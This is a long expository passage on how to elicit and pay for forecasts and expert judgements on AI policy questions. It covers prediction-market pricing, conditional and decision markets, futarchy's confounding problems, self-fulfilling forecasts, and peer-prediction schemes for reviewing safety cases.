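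A trader who can return to the market may also bluff. She pushes the price the wrong way, waits for others to follow, then profits by correcting it. Limiting each person to one trade prevents this, but only if the sponsor can check identities.

Traders who act promptly can still waste effort competing to be first. Schoenebeck and colleagues mention spectators who go to tennis matches to send scores to bettors a few seconds before the broadcast. In one of their models, this race leads traders to spend as much on research as the information is worth to society. A legislature voting on a known date doesn't benefit from getting information seconds earlier. For such cases, Schoenebeck and colleagues propose a market that collects all reports in one batch and gives every honest participant the same expected reward.

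### Money tied up until 2031

So far traders have been indifferent to when they get paid. Take a ten-year contract, with interest rates at 4% and deposits that earn nothing. Everyone believes that the event has a 5% chance. One dollar in a bank would grow to $1.48, so a buyer will pay at most

0.05 / 1.48 = 3.4 cents.

A seller has to deposit the difference between the price and $1, to cover the payout if the answer is Yes. She expects to get 95 cents back, which is worth 64 cents today, so she sells only if the price is above 36 cents. At any price between 3.4 and 36 cents, nobody trades, even though everyone agrees that the probability of Yes is 5%.

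For the billion-dollar question, with a wait of about five years and a shared belief of 10%, the range is 8 to 26 cents. Most of the range lies above what people believe, so an uncorrected price is more likely to be too high than too low. Short contracts on rare events can have the same problem. If everyone believes that an AI disaster has a 1% chance within a year, a price of 4.5 cents can persist because the profit from selling is lower than the interest forgone. Quoting that price as a 4.5% forecast would overstate the probability traders assign to a disaster more than fourfold.

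The most direct remedy is to invest the deposits and pay the interest to whoever wins. A winning ten-year contract then pays $1.48 instead of $1, and buyers and sellers again agree on a price of 5 cents. The deposits have to be in a safe asset that would keep its value even if the event traders are betting on happened, so shares in AI companies would be a poor choice.

If the platform can't pay interest, a sponsor with a small invited panel can give each trader a balance that can be used only in this market and withdrawn only after resolution, so traders lose no interest by betting it. The sponsor could instead list a contract for each year, which shortens the wait but doesn't remove the distortion for rare events. Letting sellers deposit less than their full possible loss would also narrow the range, but some might fail to pay after a disaster.

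Another option is a contract that pays out next year at the 2030 contract's market price. Traders would get their money sooner, but they would be forecasting each other's opinions, and a shared mistake could persist for years.

### Markets compared with scored polls

Hanson cites early results that favor markets. Internal markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight, and the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university-run exchange, were closer to US presidential election results than major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. But opinion polls ask people how they would vote, not who they think will win, so a sponsor learns more from comparing markets with forecasters who report probabilities and are scored for accuracy.

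Pavel Atanasov and colleagues made that comparison in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), using geopolitical questions from a US intelligence-agency tournament. The market prices were more accurate than simple averages of the polled forecasts. When the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and extremised the result, the polls beat the markets. The polls' advantage was larger on questions that stayed open longer.

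The comparison wasn't entirely even, because some of the polled forecasters worked in teams, which improves accuracy, while the traders worked alone and bet play money. In *Are Markets More Accurate than Polls?* (2019), Jason Dana and colleagues studied people who both traded and reported probabilities on the same questions. Combining the reports with the prices gave better forecasts than the prices alone, so the traders evidently knew things that their trades had not revealed.

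A scored poll is therefore a better first choice for the billion-dollar question, which will stay open for years and may attract few traders. A market is better when the sponsor doesn't know who has the relevant evidence, because anyone can trade without being invited, including employees with inside information, whose incentives a later section discusses. A sponsor who can afford both could combine them by asking each trader for a probability before she trades.

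### AI questions on existing exchanges

By late 2025 the largest exchanges were Polymarket, which uses cryptocurrency, and Kalshi, which holds a US licence. Both mainly match buyers with sellers instead of using a subsidised market maker, so a market on an AI question needs enough people who want to trade it. Manifold uses play money.

The forum post *How AI will save prediction markets* explains why serious questions attract little trading on prediction markets. Most of the trading is on sport. Gamblers like contracts that settle soon on subjects they enjoy, savers have little reason to hold contracts, and people who want insurance usually find a better product elsewhere. Skilled traders stay away when there are no less-informed traders to profit from. A question about AI damage in 2030 has almost nothing to attract gamblers. An insurer exposed to that damage might want to buy contracts,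 but if it stood to lose $1 billion, it would need far more of them than a small market could supply.

A quoted price on a thinly traded question may mean little. Fortnow and Sami compare two questions on Intrade, an Irish exchange, in January 2012. The best offers to buy and sell implied a chance of between 53.3% and 53.9% that Barack Obama would be re-elected, and of between 15.1% and 99.0% that Sarah Palin would endorse Mitt Romney. Before using an AI market's price, an official should check the gap between the best offers, how much money it would take to move the price by five points, and whether deposits earn interest. A platform's good record on elections or sport is weak evidence that its prices are accurate on questions few people trade.

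The law also limits what a sponsor can do. *CS269I*, a set of 2016 lecture notes on incentives in computer science, says that the Iowa markets were for a long time the only ones where US residents could bet real money, and that the US government acted against Intrade in 2012. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission now regulates event contracts as derivatives. Polymarket agreed in 2022 to block US users, then bought a licensed exchange in 2025 to return. Kalshi won a court case in 2024 over the right to list election contracts, and the commission dropped its appeal the following year. Several states still argued that sports contracts are gambling under state law, and by the end of 2025 federal courts had ruled for the states in some cases and against them in others.

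Some AI questions also risk a ban, because US law allows the commission to prohibit event contracts that involve terrorism, war or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The billion-dollar question counts deliberate misuse, so a contract on it would pay out after some serious crimes. Limiting the question to accidents might satisfy the commission but would leave out much of what the audits are meant to prevent. A scored poll in which the sponsor pays forecasters and nobody stakes their own money should avoid most of these difficulties.

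## Forecasting what a policy would do

A legislature deciding whether to require audits needs to know the probability of a billion-dollar incident with the requirement and without it. A sponsor could ask forecasters for both probabilities, wait for the legislature to decide, then pay them on the question whose condition came true and cancel the other. This method has two separate faults. Honest answers may not measure the effect of audits, and forecasters have a reason to lie if the legislature acts on their answers.

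### Why honest answers can mislead

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains the first fault with an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Suppose forecasters estimate US deaths if the government mandates masks and deaths if it does not. Governments are more likely to mandate masks when a pandemic is severe, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate. Officials could then mistake the forecast for evidence that a mandate causes deaths, as *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out.

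The same thing can happen with audits. Suppose there is a 20% chance that serious near misses will make AI look dangerous by the end of 2027. Suppose also that the legislature is much more likely to require audits if that happens, and that audits cut the risk by 30% either way.

| | AI looks dangerous (20%) | AI looks safe (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the legislature requires audits | 80% | 10% |
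| Chance of the incident without audits | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of the incident with audits | 21% | 3.5% |

If all we know is that the legislature required audits, the chance that AI looks dangerous is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or two-thirds. The probability of an incident given audits is then two-thirds of 21% plus one-third of 3.5%, which is 15.2%. The same calculation gives 6.3% without audits. Audits would lower the risk from 10% to 7%, but comparing these two conditional probabilities makes them seem to raise it by nine percentage points.

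The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, writes this distinction in statisticians' notation. P(incident | audits) is the probability of an incident once we learn that audits exist, and P(incident | do(audits)) is the probability if we impose them. The legislature needs the second probability, but a conditional question with a proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for estimating the first.

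The bias can also make a policy look more effective than it is. A legislature that requires audits might also fund better cybersecurity, and the audits would get credit for the effects of both. Fixing the decision date well before the outcome stops the incident from causing the audits, but near misses could still cause both, so the bias could remain.

### Asking a better question

Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose asking forecasters to assume that the government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged in the short run. Forecasters then don't have to consider what would lead a government to act. The compulsory audits would start in 2028, so the question should specify that the legislature passes the law this week, without new evidence of danger.

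The sponsor must also choose what to compare this with, because the choice could change the decision. An ordinary forecast of the incident, 8.4% in the example, includes the chance that the legislature will require audits later anyway. Passing the law now removes only 1.4 points from that forecast, compared with three points if the alternative is no audits at all. On the earlier cost figures, the law has to remove two points to be better than no audits, and it does. To be better than waiting, it has to remove only 1.5 points, because the country might pay for audits later even if it doesn't pass the law now. The law falls just short of this, since waiting saves money if AI goes on looking safe.

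Nobody can check a forecast of what a law would do if the legislature didn't pass it, so paying for such forecasts requires the methods in the next section.

Random assignment keeps the answers checkable. If a coin toss decides whether to require audits, the result is unrelated to how dangerous AI is, and the two conditional forecasts are 10% and 7%. Few legislatures would decide a national law by coin toss, but a regulator could choose at random which developers face audits first. Billion-dollar incidents are too rare to allow a comparison of the two groups, so the forecasts would have to be about something more common, such as serious flaws that users find after a model's release.

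Deciding a few cases at random reduces the bias only slightly if forecasters are also paid when the legislature decides. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a critique of government by markets, calculates the effect. If a coin decides a fraction ε of cases, a policy's chance of adoption changes from a to (1 − ε)a + ε/2. With ε at 5%, the misleading forecasts of 15.2% and 6.3% become 14.4% and 6.4%. Paying forecasters only when the coin decides would remove the bias.

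A sponsor can also pose the question shortly before the decision, when forecasters already know whether AI looks dangerous. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, recommends announcing the timing of a decision just before making it, and letting people with access to the decision maker's information trade in the market. If the traders know everything relevant that the legislators know, the vote reveals nothing new about the danger. But the forecast then arrives too late to help anyone draft the law.

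| How the sponsor asks | With audits | Without audits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional questions | 15.2% | 6.3% |
| Coin decides 5% of cases, every case pays | 14.4% | 6.4% |
| Law passed this week, or coin decides | 7% | 10% |
| Eve of the vote, AI looks dangerous | 21% | 30% |
| Eve of the vote, AI looks safe | 3.5% | 5% |

### When forecasts choose the policy

In a *decision market*, which Hanson proposed in 1999, traders forecast the result of each possible action in a separate market, and the decision maker uses the prices to choose an action. The markets for the other actions are cancelled, and their traders get their money back.

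Suppose an agency could have either government inspectors (policy A) or private firms (policy B) carry out audits. Success means auditors test every covered model before its release in 2028. The market forecast is an 80% chance of success under A and 30% under B, and the agency always picks the policy with the higher forecast. The last expert to trade believes the right figures are 80% and 78%.

If she is honest, she raises B to 78%. The agency picks A and cancels B's market, which is the only one she improved, so she earns nothing. If she claims 81% for B, the agency picks B, and her expected log score, measured against the previous forecast of 30%, is

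0.78 ln(0.81/0.30) + 0.22 ln(0.19/0.70) ≈ 0.49.

With the liquidity parameter b at $100, that is $49. The agency has adopted the policy she considers worse. She could do slightly better by reporting 78% for B and pushing A down to 70%. The agency would again pick B, and her lie about A would cost her nothing because the agency would cancel that market.

The damage here is only two points, but it can be larger. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company follows such a market and chooses solar energy, although the expert thinks solar has a 33% chance of making a profit and wind has a 40% chance. None of these experts has a personal stake in which option is chosen. A later section covers experts who do.

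### Giving every policy a chance

No payment formula can solve this problem if the agency always picks the policy with the best forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a decision market can make honesty strictly best for each forecast only if every action always has some chance of being chosen.

The proof uses two experts who disagree only about policy B, at a point when the agency won't pick B whatever they report. They agree about how likely each of the other policies is to succeed, so any given report has the same expected payment for both. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both, because their beliefs about B differ.

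The agency can fix the problem if every policy has some chance of being chosen. It draws the policy at random, with probabilities that depend on the final forecasts, and divides each expert's score by the probability of the policy it drew. If B has a 5% chance, the expert is paid for her forecast about B only one time in twenty, but she is paid twenty times as much. On average she earns what she would if the agency could try every policy and score her on all of them. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare equally for all the questions if any of them might be marked and the less likely ones count for proportionately more.

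Here is the expert's average score under both rules. In the last column, the agency gives the favourite a 95% chance and the other policy 5%.

| Report for A and B | Agency always picks the favourite | Agency draws, and divides the score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 78% (honest) | 0 | 0.491 |
| 80% and 81% | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| 70% and 78% | 0.491 | 0.465 |

Honesty now pays best, but the sums at stake are much larger. With b at $100, the honest expert usually gets nothing. When the draw picks B, she receives $1,911 if it succeeds and owes $2,315 if it fails, so she needs a large deposit and a tolerance for risk. The sponsor could also lose more. The earlier market that could justify $500 of research might cost up to $34,500. If a policy has a 5% chance of being picked, its market could cost up to $690,000, and at 1%, up to $3.45 million. The possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches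 zero.

Chen and colleagues suggest using the budget to set the minimum probability of choosing each policy. The agency divides the most it could owe on a policy, before scaling, by its budget. The result is the lowest probability it can give that policy without risking going over budget, and the favourite gets the remaining probability. If the agency could owe up to $34,500 on either policy before scaling and has $345,000 to spend, it must give each a probability of at least 10%.

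Traders can buy shares instead of having their forecasts scored. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a design in which a share in a policy with a 5% chance of being drawn pays $20 if the agency draws that policy and it succeeds. Buyers get no refund if the agency draws another policy, so they can lose at most the purchase price.

The agency must then be willing to carry out a policy it believes to be worse. Chen and colleagues concede that this is "simply not credible behavior" for a manager choosing between two employees. It is even less credible for a legislature. If traders expect the decision-maker to ignore a random draw it dislikes, they have the same reason to lie as before.

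### Avoiding the draw

An agency that needs only a recommendation can hire one expert and, as Chen and colleagues suggest, offer her a percentage of the profit. To also learn how likely her recommended policy is to succeed, the agency can ask her to name a policy and a probability r. It then pays her 2r − r² if the policy succeeds and −r² if it fails, in units of $1,000, plus a flat $1,000 so that she never owes money. On the earlier tangent-line graph, this payment corresponds to the curve G = r². The curve's bend makes reporting her true probability her best choice, and its upward slope makes her prefer policies that are likelier to succeed. Before the flat fee, she expects 0.64 units from recommending A and 0.61 from B, so she recommends A at 80%. But this works for only one expert, and the agency learns little about the policy she rejected.

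With several experts, keeping their reports secret from one another can replace randomness. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) describes such a scheme for lenders who ask villagers which neighbours will repay a loan. The agency could use it by promising each expert, say, $1,000 if the chosen policy succeeds. An expert who gives policy A an 80% chance of success and policy B 78% then values A at $800 and B at $780. The agency picks the policy with the highest total reported value and charges each expert for any loss her report causes the others, a version of the Clarke and Groves rule from the shared-database example. Because everyone reports at the same time, nobody knows which reports will be decisive, and any lie might make the agency choose the wrong policy.

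This is consistent with the theorem of Chen and colleagues, which is about traders who see the earlier forecasts. York and colleagues treat each person's belief as fixed, but experts on AI risk would often change their minds if they saw one another's reports, so the scheme suits them less well. York and colleagues had begun a trial with 100 farm borrowers in Uganda when they published the design.

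### The dispute over futarchy

Hanson calls government by decision market *futarchy*. Voters or their representatives would choose a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy if traders expected welfare to be higher with it than without it. He argues that democracies often fail because they neglect information that someone already has, and that markets reward people for supplying it.

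*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a forum post that Dynomight dates to 2015, used the example of a US presidential election to argue that choosing policies with conditional prediction markets would lead to bad choices, because the prices don't measure causal effects. Dynomight argues that the problem remains even if the government commits to following the prices, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds the contracts on the other.

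A is the better coin, but B's contracts are worth more if traders might find out what B is before the market closes. If B turns out to always land heads, the traders holding its contracts win. If it turns out to always land tails, its price collapses and they get their money back.

Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders and revealed the truth about B a day before the close. As Hanson recounts, they bid B far above A until then, but the prices were right by the time of the decision. Dynomight answered with a version in which the error can last. On any day, the market has a 1 in 30 chance of closing and an equal chance of revealing what B is. If the decision comes first, B's contracts pay off 59% of the time. If the revelation comes first, they either win or get refunded. The fair price p therefore satisfies

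0.5(0.59 − p) + 0.5 × 0.59(1 − p) = 0,

which gives 74 cents. Even a trick coin with only a 45% chance of heads would sell for 62 cents and beat the 60% coin.

Hanson agrees that both markets are biased, but considers the flaw minor because it occurs only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. A government can avoid this by holding the market just before it decides. If it doesn't know when it will decide, it can hold a market before each possible date, with "wait" as a third option.

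*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the market can cause the problem by itself. Suppose there is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe the market would approve the statue only in a strong economy, they will treat approval as a sign of prosperity. Contracts that pay out if it is approved then rise in value, and the wasteful statue gets built. A useful bailout could fail because approving it signals a crisis. Compulsory audits could fail in the same way, since approving them could signal that traders know of serious danger.

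The disagreement is about whether traders learn anything from the final decision that they could not already learn from prices. If prices just before the close reflect everything traders know about the economy, approving the bull reveals nothing more, and the price of its contracts should fall by the cost of the statue. Even according to the critique, the bias shrinks as traders' information improves. But approval could reveal a lot in a thinly traded market, where a few late orders settle the result. Markets on AI questions are likely to be thin, so Hanson's remedy is weakest for them.

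Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can fix the problem if the organiser always cancels bets below a certain price. As in the proof about policy B, bets that never settle can't reward accuracy. Random draws with scaled payments fix both the causal fault and the strategic one. Even if traders learn that coin B always lands tails, the organiser still flips it 5% of the time, and a contract that pays $1 divided by the coin's chance of being flipped is worth 59 cents, as it should be.

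Payments need to be scaled even when the market only advises. In the critique's example, a contractor called Pork, Inc. wants a government contract. A coin flip decides 1% of cases, and bets settle only in those. In the other cases, officials follow the higher price 80% of the time. If Pork pushes up its own price, it loses its stake only one time in 200, so it could profitably risk about 158 times what the contract is worth to it. Honest traders have little reason to bet against it because they are rarely paid. Multiplying the payments by 200 would restore their reward and Pork's expected loss, but would require enormous deposits.

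### What trials have found

Evidence from real decisions is scarce. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like proposed car features, conditional on Ford testing them. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz found that features with low and middling prices did much worse than their prices implied. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* attributes this to traders assuming that any feature Ford chose to test had some merit. But Ford told the researchers that it had not shown some of the features to customers and may have cancelled those markets, so the apparent failures might be features that were never tested.

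*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) reports simulations in which a decision maker had to pick one of two urns, hoping for the red type. Software agents drew balls that gave clues to each urn's type, changed the forecast one after another, and learned by trial and error to raise their scores. When the decision maker chose an urn at random and scaled the payments, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When it always chose the urn forecast as most likely to be red, they learned to manipulate the forecasts, yet the decisions were often surprisingly good. This suggests that an agency unwilling to choose at random might still get useful advice, though simple agents with two urns are poor stand-ins for experts on AI.

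Futarchy's main users are cryptocurrency projects. Butter's *futarchy today* (2024) describes MetaDAO, which judges proposals by their expected effect on a token's price. It also describes plans for markets that would allocate funding according to other measures. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a proposer to make the token's price under approval exceed its price under rejection without adding comparable value, and concludes that human reviewers still have to screen proposals. A token's price also depends heavily on confidence, so a policy may raise it merely by signaling strength. Futarchy's success in these projects would be weak evidence about whether markets can choose rules for AI.

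### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can change the outcome even when no rule ties a decision to it. Suppose the legislature would require audits if the sponsor published an incident probability of at least 9%, and audits would lower the true probability from 10% to 7%. No published number can then be correct, because publishing 9% or more leads to audits and a true probability of 7%, while publishing anything lower leaves the true probability at 10%.

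The difficulty disappears if the legislature responds gradually. Say that its chance of requiring audits is five times the published probability p, up to 100%. The true probability is then

f(p) = 0.10 − 0.03 × 5p = 0.10 − 0.15p.

The sponsor needs a *fixed point*, a number that is still right after it is published. Setting f(p) equal to p gives p = 0.10/1.15, or 8.7%. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that a fixed point exists whenever the response has no sudden jumps. To find it, the sponsor can ask forecasters what would happen if 5%, 10% or 15% were published, and look for where their answer equals the published figure. It also works here to start at 10% and repeatedly replace the figure with the answer, which gives 8.5%, then 8.7%. If the legislature reacted very strongly, the numbers could swing back and forth instead of settling.

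People's responses to a forecast can have several fixed points, meaning that several different forecasts would each come true if published. A forecast of rapid AI progress might attract the investment that brings it about, while a forecast of slow progress might scare investors off and so come true as well. The sponsor then needs a criterion other than accuracy to choose which to publish.

A forecaster paid by a proper scoring rule may not report a fixed point even when there is only one. If the sponsor publishes her report r, her expected Brier penalty is

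(r − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r)).

The forecaster can lower the second term by making the outcome easier to predict. In the example, her best report is about 13.5%, which prompts enough audits to bring the true probability of an incident down to 8.0%. She exaggerates the danger because she gains more from making an incident unlikely than she loses by reporting too high a probability.

A sponsor can often avoid the problem by publishing a separate forecast for each policy instead of one overall number. The forecasts of 10% without audits and 7% with them stay correct whatever the legislature does, provided that publishing them affects the risk only through the audit decision. If developers read them and take extra precautions, the sponsor has to look for a fixed point again.

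Another approach is to make forecasters compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) studies zero-sum payments, in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss. Suppose two forecasters each receive their own score minus the other's. If one steers the world towards an easily predicted outcome, both scores rise, so she gains nothing unless her forecast is also more accurate than the other's.

Zero-sum payments can let a decision maker pick the best action without drawing lots. The decision maker chooses an action that the forecasters disagree about, if there is one, and otherwise the action with the best forecast. A lie about any action creates a disagreement, which leads the decision maker to test that action, and the liar expects to lose money. If all the forecasters are honest and have the same information, they agree, and the decision maker picks the best action. But honest forecasters with different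 evidence would disagree, and the agency could end up adopting a policy because they disagreed about it. Because the payments add up to zero, the sponsor would also need to pay a separate fee to persuade anyone to take part.

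## Paying for judgements that no one can check

Every payment described so far has depended on an outcome that someone eventually observes, but some judgements have no such outcome. Suppose an AI developer submits a *safety case*, a written argument with evidence that its model is safe enough to release, and a regulator asks outside reviewers whether it is adequate. An incident, or years without one, could follow either a sound case or a flawed one. As with forecasts about a law that never passes, the regulator can only compare people's reports with one another.

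### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme, *output agreement*, pays two people when their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game whose players labelled pictures. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 schemes for unverifiable answers, gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but types only "lynx" because she expects her partner to see only a lynx.

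The same thing can happen with safety cases, as we can show with numbers from an example in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004). In our version, half of all cases are sound. A reviewer finds a sound case adequate 85% of the time and a flawed one adequate 45% of the time. Two reviewers read the same case and make independent errors.

A reviewer who finds the case inadequate should think it 79% likely to be flawed. The chance that her colleague finds it adequate is then

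0.214 × 0.85 + 0.786 × 0.45 = 53.6%.

She is nearly 80% sure the case is flawed, but she is more likely to match her colleague if she calls it adequate. If both reviewers reason this way, they approve everything and the regulator learns nothing.

### Scoring what a report predicts

Under Miller and colleagues' *peer-prediction* method, each reviewer still gives only a verdict. The regulator uses it to forecast the other reviewer's verdict, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. The forecast chance that the other reviewer says "adequate" is 71.2% after a verdict of "adequate" and 53.6% after "inadequate". If the regulator uses the log score and the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer can expect the following scores.

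| Her verdict | Score if the other says adequate | Score if the other says inadequate | Average if she found it adequate | Average if she found it inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.60 | −0.76 |
| Inadequate | −0.62 | −0.77 | −0.67 | −0.69 |

Honesty is best in the last two columns. Because the log score is proper, she wants the regulator to use the forecast she believes, and her honest verdict produces it. She doesn't have to do the calculation herself, but she has to trust the regulator to do it correctly. As with other proper scores, the regulator can add a flat fee and scale up the payments.

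But scaling up the payments is expensive. A reviewer who says "adequate" without opening the file averages −0.656, and one who reads it and reports honestly averages −0.632. If a careful review takes $2,000 worth of her time, the gap between the highest and lowest payments has to be about $75,000 to make reading worthwhile.

The regulator also has to know the starting probability and the error rates, and the reviewers have to believe the same numbers. Suppose one reviewer believes that 90% of safety cases are sound. Even after finding this one inadequate, she thinks there is a 73% chance that her colleague will approve it. The regulator's forecast if she reports "adequate" is closer to 73% than its forecast if she reports "inadequate", so she does better by lying.

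### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, published in 2004, doesn't require the sponsor to know the prior. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what percentage of respondents will give each answer. If she gives answer k, her score is

ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + α Σ_j x_j ln(y_j / x_j).

Here x_j is the share of respondents who gave answer j, ȳ_j is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, y_j is her own prediction, and α is a positive weight that the sponsor chooses.

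The first term, the information score, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of respondents answer "high risk" and everyone predicted that 25% would. Each of them earns ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. The other 60% gave an answer that was predicted to get 75%, so each of them earns ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22.

The second term rewards accurate predictions. It is zero for someone who predicted 40%, and 0.40 ln(0.25/0.40) + 0.60 ln(0.75/0.60) = −0.05 for someone who predicted 25%. If α is 1, the scores add up to zero, so the sponsor again has to pay a separate fee.

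To see why the information score rewards honesty, let ω be the truth about the safety case (sound or flawed) and s another reviewer's impression of it. If impressions are independent given the truth, Bayes' rule gives

P(k | ω) / P(k | s) = P(ω | k, s) / P(ω | s).

In a large, honest group, the left side is the actual frequency of answer k divided by the other reviewer's prediction of it. The information score is the average logarithm of that ratio over all reviewers. The right side is the factor by which the other reviewer's probability for the truth would rise if she learned that a colleague had impression k. Suppose a reviewer who found the case adequate gives a 35% chance that it is flawed. Hearing that a colleague found it inadequate would raise this to 66%, a factor of 1.9. If the case is flawed, 55% of reviewers find it inadequate, while she predicted 29%, which is also a ratio of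 1.9.

A respondent's information score is therefore the average improvement in log score that her answer would bring to the others, much like a trader's payment under the market scoring rule. Since the log score is proper, she expects the largest improvement from an honest answer. In a large group of reviewers like those above, someone who finds the case inadequate expects a score of 0.15 if she says so and −0.19 if she lies, even though she still expects most of the group to call it adequate.

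The proof needs a common prior, a large group and a short list of possible answers. It also assumes that people who give the same answer expect the same answers from others. A reviewer who says "inadequate" because her standards are unusually strict violates this assumption, since she can infer little from her own verdict about what the others will say. Later versions work with as few as two respondents. But Lehmann notes that, in published data, respondents often start from very different priors. He also describes a survey on long-term energy prices in which the truth serum gave high scores to experts who predicted that oil in Australia would rise by 11–25% or by more than 50%, and a negative score to those who predicted 26–50%. No sensible measure of accuracy would rank the middle range below both of the others. Researchers have nonetheless proposed using the truth serum to set insurance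 fees for AI developers, which a later section discusses.

### Empty agreement, and how many questions it takes to prevent it

In both methods, honesty is a reviewer's best strategy only if the others are honest. Under peer prediction, two reviewers who always say "adequate" each score −0.34, which is better than the average of −0.63 for reading and reporting honestly. Neither can gain by changing her report, so this is an uninformative equilibrium. Under the truth serum, everyone can give the same answer and predict that 100% of respondents will give it. They all score zero, which is also the average for honest respondents when α is 1, but they don't have to do the reading.

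When reviewers judge many similar cases, the regulator can make it less profitable for them to agree without doing the reviews. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh introduced this approach in 2013. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version called correlated agreement. With two possible verdicts, a reviewer gains a point if she and a colleague agree on a case, and loses a point if her verdict on it matches the colleague's verdict on a different case. If both always say "adequate", she gains one point and loses one, for a total of zero. Honest reviewers with the error rates above agree on the same case 62.5% of the time and match across different cases 54.5% of the time, so they average 0.08 points. At that average, each point would have to be worth $25,000 to cover a $2,000 review.

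These methods assume that the questions are independent draws from the same distribution and that a reviewer treats them all alike. But there is only one billion-dollar question, and a regulator might receive only a few safety cases a year, each for a different model with different dangers. The regulator could split each case into fifty smaller questions, but a reviewer who distrusts the developer's tests would give low marks on many of them, so her answers would not be independent. For one-off questions, a sponsor can pay people to predict another expert panel's forecast, which the next section covers.

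*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) examines how many cases two reviewers must share for a payment rule to work however their impressions are related. Distorting a report must never raise the average payment, and unrelated reports must earn zero on average. With three or fewer shared cases, the only rules that qualify pay zero on average, whatever the reviewers do. With four or five cases and two possible verdicts, the only measure that qualifies, apart from changes of scale, is Yuqing Kong's *determinant mutual information*. Other measures become possible from six cases on.

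In its simplest form, Kong's rule splits four cases into two pairs. A pair scores 1 if the reviewers agree on both cases and call one adequate and the other inadequate. It scores −1 if they disagree on both and each reviewer gives one verdict of each kind, and 0 otherwise. The payment is proportional to the product of the two pairs' scores. A reviewer who always gives the same verdict gets zero, but the product averages only 0.0064 for our honest reviewers. For the average payment to cover four $2,000 reviews, the largest payment would have to be $1.25 million. Four cases are enough in theory, but with reviewers this error-prone the regulator would need many more.

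### Bonuses, borderline cases and rankings

Most of these proofs assume that people care only about their average score. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption, because employers often pay a bonus only above some threshold. They consider the *peer truth serum*, which pays more for matching on a rarer answer. In our example, a match on "inadequate" would pay 1/0.35 = 2.86 and a match on "adequate" 1/0.65 = 1.54. An honest reviewer averages 1.18, and one who always says "inadequate" averages 1.00. But the reviewer who always says "inadequate" gets the top score 35% of the time and the honest one only 16%, so a bonus for the top score alone would reward lying.

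Zhang and colleagues instead ask for *stochastic dominance*, meaning that honesty gives a reviewer at least as good a chance as any lie of reaching any given score. Using the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize achieves this, as with the lottery tickets described earlier, but it adds luck, which makes careful reviewers harder to tell from careless ones. Their own proposal, *enforced agreement*, keeps the two easier to tell apart. The regulator decides in advance how many cases will count as adequate. If the figure is five out of ten and a reviewer approves seven, the regulator changes two of her approvals, chosen at random, to rejections before comparing her answers with a colleague's. She then gains nothing by approving extra cases to match the majority. Enforced agreement guarantees stochastic dominance only when there are two possible answers.

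Another common assumption is that a reviewer's impression is no more detailed than her verdict. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, show what happens when it is. Suppose that reviewers' impressions of quality are numbers centred on zero, with half the variation coming from the case and half from the reviewer's own error. The regulator tells them to approve anything above 0.1 and pays them for agreeing with a colleague. A reviewer whose impression is 0.11 knows that part of it is probably error and sees only a 48% chance that her colleague's is above 0.1, so she rejects the case. Once reviewers like her do this, the effective standard rises to perhaps 0.13. Those just above the new standard then have the same reason to reject, and it keeps rising until everyone rejects every case.

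Scoring across many cases can stop this drift. In many settings, though, only one standard is then stable. That standard depends on how impressions are distributed, not on what the regulator asked for, so a regulator that wants a strict standard may be unable to get one. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for low, medium or high ratings and converting them into verdicts afterwards, which gives the regulator more standards to choose from.

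A regulator could also ask for rankings. In Chen, Feng and colleagues' *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026), reviewers rank several items from best to worst and earn more for each pair that a colleague puts in the same order. Ranking five safety cases, for example, gives ten pairs. Paying for agreement works here because reviewers have no reason to expect one order of a pair over the other before anyone reads the cases, so after reading, a reviewer's best guess about her colleague's order is her own. The proof allows for detailed private impressions, reviewers of differing accuracy, and any attitude to risk.

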